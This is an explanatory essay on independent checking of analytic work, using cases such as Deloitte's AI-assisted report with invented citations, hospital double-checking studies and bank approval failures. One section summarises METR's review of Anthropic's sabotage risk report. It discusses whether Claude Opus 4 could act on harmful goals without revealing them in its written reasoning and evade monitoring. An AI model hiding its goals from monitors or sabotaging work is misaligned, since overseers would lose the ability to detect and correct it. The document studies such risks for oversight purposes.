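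It is harder to judge whether a report meets the standards. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* questions whether assessors can apply them consistently, whether they capture good reasoning, and whether good reasoning makes judgements more accurate. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people rate 64 reports against criteria based on the directive. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, but averages across several raters were much more consistent. The researchers recommended at least three raters. If the health agency wants an overall score for a brief's reasoning, it should therefore not rely on one rater.

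Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, holds authors responsible for reviews they produce with AI. Its 2025 joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence allows authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of their review. They must also report any AI that made or suggested judgements. These rules prevent authors from blaming the software, but they do not provide an independent check. For that, Cochrane relies on its editors and peer reviewers, and on its usual practice of having two people make the important decisions separately.

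Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires confirmation by two people for only one use of AI, which is identifying someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although these areas include some of the situations in which a false match could do the most harm.

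Once the postponed rules apply, the same article would require human oversight of a triage tool, but it wouldn't require two people. Those overseeing the tool would have to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and be able to override or stop the tool.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

An organisation that buys analysis from outside still needs someone to check it. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to examine the system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Much of it is automated, and the department wanted independent assurance that the system followed the law, so Deloitte was itself a kind of checker.

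The department published the report in August 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. The report also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment on robodebt, an earlier scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. It misspelt the judge's name as well.

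The department replaced the report in early October. The new version left out the quotation and had 127 references instead of 141. It also disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which the department licensed and hosted in its own cloud account. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

Deloitte and the department said the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. Rudge pointed out that the new version had replaced some single invented references with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims had not come from any particular source. Both could be right, because a conclusion can be true even if its author looked for supporting evidence only afterwards. But readers have no reason to trust such a conclusion until someone has checked that evidence.

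Either organisation could have caught the invented book by searching for its title, the easiest of all the checks. Under the British rules, the commissioning department stays accountable even when a contractor acts as analyst, assurer and approver. The health agency should likewise keep the checker's role when it buys research. The contract could require a claim ledger and disclosure of any AI use, and let the agency withhold the last payment until the brief passes its checks.

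### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried a more thorough arrangement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic had the report reviewed by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It published both reviews.

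For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received an unredacted version of the report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data from Anthropic. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on, questioned staff, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It compared the confidential and public versions, which outsiders could not do, and judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable.

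METR sorted its objections by their effect on the conclusion:

| Severity | Meaning | Earlier version of the review | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion | 17 | 9 |
| Significant | Adds real uncertainty about a claim, but does not affect the main conclusion | 6 | 3 |
| Critical | Likely to affect the main conclusion | 0 | 0 |

Some of the 12 remaining objections were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. Anthropic had addressed many of them in its report.

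The most important dispute was over the claim that Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If so, a model with harmful goals would probably have revealed them in its written reasoning. METR replied that the model might be able to act on a simple goal almost instinctively, without written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR became slightly less confident in the report's conclusion but still agreed that the risk was very low.

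METR also rejected some of the supporting evidence. Anthropic had cited how easily outsiders could trick Opus 4 as a sign of its limited abilities, but METR thought this was almost irrelevant to how well the model could carry out a complex plan. METR also wanted the report to identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. The health agency's checker asks the same question about each claim in the triage brief.

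According to Bowman and colleagues, the internal reviewers also accepted the overall risk level while doubting parts of the argument and evidence. The report's writers largely agreed with both reviews. They thought more time might have settled some of the remaining disagreements but chose to publish without waiting. The exercise led them to revise their account of how sabotage might happen and supported changes in training intended to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

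METR had the expertise to challenge Anthropic and could publish its disagreements, but it could not stop a release, and Opus 4 was already in use. It also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and acknowledged that the process would not withstand a developer determined to game it. The review is good evidence that an outsider can improve an honest report, but much weaker evidence of what would happen with a dishonest one.

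The arrangement has continued. In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR received five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR released two reviews of Anthropic's argument about the dangers of automating AI research (METR, 2026). In both cases, METR specified which version each review covered and promised a further review if the final public text differed in a way that affected its opinion.

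METR has also started to assess risks itself instead of only reviewing a company's argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor who starts from the risk can raise dangers that a company's report leaves out, just as a challenger who runs a new search can find studies that the gatherer missed. But all four companies took part voluntarily, so METR still depended on their cooperation.

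### How separation fails

The simplest failure is approving work without reading it. After the American housing crash, mortgage companies needed sworn statements before they could repossess homes. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without personally verifying their contents. In an ordinary working month, that is about one a minute. A manager who compared the number of signatures with the hours available would have seen that he could not be reading them. The health agency can make the same comparison using its verification record. If someone has approved 100 claims in 20 minutes, Lund should ask how they checked them.

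Checkers may also relax because they know someone else will look. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but also sent them almost $894 million of its own money. The bank required three people to approve the payment. To keep the larger sum inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields on a screen, but all three believed one was enough. Each of them looked at the transaction, but because they shared this misunderstanding, the second and third approvals added no protection and may have made the first person feel safer. The bank could instead have given one approver a different task, such as calculating how much money was about to leave the bank.

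Pressure from above can make a checker less likely to act on a problem they notice. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on trades made by its London office. The unit responsible had wanted a new model that would show less risk in its trades, and the bank's model reviewers approved one that January. An internal investigation found some evidence that pressure from the unit had made the reviewers hurry and might have made them more willing to overlook flaws. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved one measure of risk. SR 11-7 had called for effective challenge nine months before the approval, but a rule about independence is of little use if the people waiting for an approval can pressure the reviewer.

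At the health agency, Khan should therefore report to someone outside the team that wants the tool. That team should have no say in Khan's pay or promotion and should not be able to replace Khan halfway through. If the agency is too small for this, it can borrow an analyst from another agency and lend one in return.

Even experts make mistakes when they trust automated output. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. A human checker who sees "verified by AI" beside a claim may be no more sceptical than these radiologists, so checkers have another reason to record their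 verdict before seeing anyone else's.

### Double-checking medicines

The best measurements of what a second check adds come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of the practice, but only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and the evidence was too weak to establish whether double-checking works better than a single check.

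Westbrook and colleagues then watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital, for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared it with the patient's records. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
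| Second nurse checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| First nurse gave the second information that could influence the check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where the rules required double-checking, it had no clear link with errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), a result consistent with either a substantial benefit or a modest harm. The comparison was imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a full double-check.

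The study cannot show that independent checks fail, because the nurses rarely did one. If the first nurse announces "five milligrams", the second is likely to read the dose the same way. The nurses were following the rule as their hospital recorded it, and a signature sheet would have shown nearly perfect compliance.

When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and those doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it. However, the doses they chose may also have differed in other ways that the statistical adjustments did not fully account for.

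Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. That time would be well spent if it prevented serious mistakes, but a hospital could also use it for fewer, properly independent checks. Checking medicines is different from checking research claims, so the size of the effect may not be the same. The health agency should still expect little benefit from a second person who reads the first person's verdict and signs beneath it.

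### What a check is worth

A check costs money whether or not it finds anything. Suppose it takes six minutes for each of the brief's 100 claims. That is ten hours, or $800 at $80 an hour. If the checker finds seven of the ten errors, and each would have had a 5 per cent chance of doing harm, the check prevents an average of 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 harmful errors. It pays for itself when

cost of one harmful error > cost of the check ÷ (errors removed × chance that each does harm).

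Here the break-even point is $800 ÷ 0.35, or about $2,300. A mistake in an internal newsletter would rarely cost that much, but buying an unsafe triage tool could cost far more. The table compares this with other ways to spend the money.

| Check | Cost | Errors removed | Chance of harm from each | Break-even cost of a harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful check of all 100 claims | $800 | 7 | 5% | $2,300 |
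| The same hours with a checker who finds one error | $800 | 1 | 5% | $16,000 |
| A second careful check, with unrelated misses | $800 | 2.1 | 5% | $7,600 |
| A second careful check, with an error correlation of 0.3 | $800 | 1.5 | 5% | $10,900 |
| Only the ten claims that the recommendation depends on | $80 | 0.7 | 50% | $230 |

The last row assumes that, on average, one of the ten decisive claims is wrong, and that such an error has a 50% chance of causing harm. Checking those ten prevents as much expected harm as checking all 100 did in the first row, at a tenth of the price. The two rows use different assumptions about harm, so they do not describe the same brief, but the comparison supports checking the decisive claims first.

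False objections add to the cost. If the checker also objects to nine sound claims and each objection takes 20 minutes to settle, the agency pays another $240 and the first break-even point rises to about $3,000. Delay can also do harm, particularly if patients are waiting for a tool that works.

The 5 per cent chance of harm is uncertain, so the agency can calculate the break-even chance, below which the check would cost more than it saves. If harm would cost $100,000, the first check is worth its cost as long as each error has more than about a 1 in 875 chance of causing harm. Because 5 per cent is far above that, a rough estimate is enough to justify the check. If the break-even chance is close to the estimated one, the agency can check the decisive claims first and use the results to decide whether to check the rest.

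### Matching effort to the stakes

Few organisations will do this calculation for every document, so the agency needs standing rules that consider more than cost. It should take more care over decisions that it cannot reverse, that affect people who had no say in them, or that depend on a single brief.

| Decision | Checks | Who can approve the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to read more about triage tools | Automatic checks of references and figures; a colleague reads the decisive claims | Any analyst who did not write it |
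| Whether to try the tool at one hospital for three months | All five checks on the decisive claims and a random sample; one challenger | A senior analyst outside the project |
| Whether to buy it for every hospital | The same checks, plus a separate search, several challengers and an outside reviewer | The adjudicator, before the director decides |

The agency should set the level of review before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a sponsor may describe the purchase as routine to avoid a thorough one. If a trial turns into a permanent purchase, the brief has to pass the stricter checks, even if its text has not changed.

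Khan also needs specific powers. A claim that fails a check stays out of the brief until the gatherer corrects it or Lund overrules the result in writing. Khan can see the sources and raw data without the sponsor's permission, and can take a dispute to someone above both the sponsor and Lund. But Khan should not be able to block the purchase alone. A checker with an unlimited veto and no responsibility for delays has a strong incentive to be too cautious, and a patient harmed by waiting may never appear in the agency's records.

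### A minimum version for one person

Someone working alone cannot satisfy the British rule that the analyst and the assurer must be different people, but can catch many errors in about two hours. The first step is to write down the conclusion, the result that would overturn it, and up to ten claims it depends on. A program or a quick search can then check that every reference exists.

The next day, the researcher opens the source for each decisive claim and answers the question from it before looking at the draft. At six minutes each, ten claims take an hour. The researcher can also have a strong model from another developer look for the best case against the conclusion, which takes a few minutes, and then check its objections against the sources. If there is time for only one of these steps, reading the sources for the decisive claims is probably the best choice.

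The finished work should include a note such as "I checked the ten main claims myself; an AI model reviewed the argument; no other person has checked either." Two people who work alone can do better by exchanging their decisive claims and sources and spending an hour each checking the other's, so that both have a checker who did not write the work.
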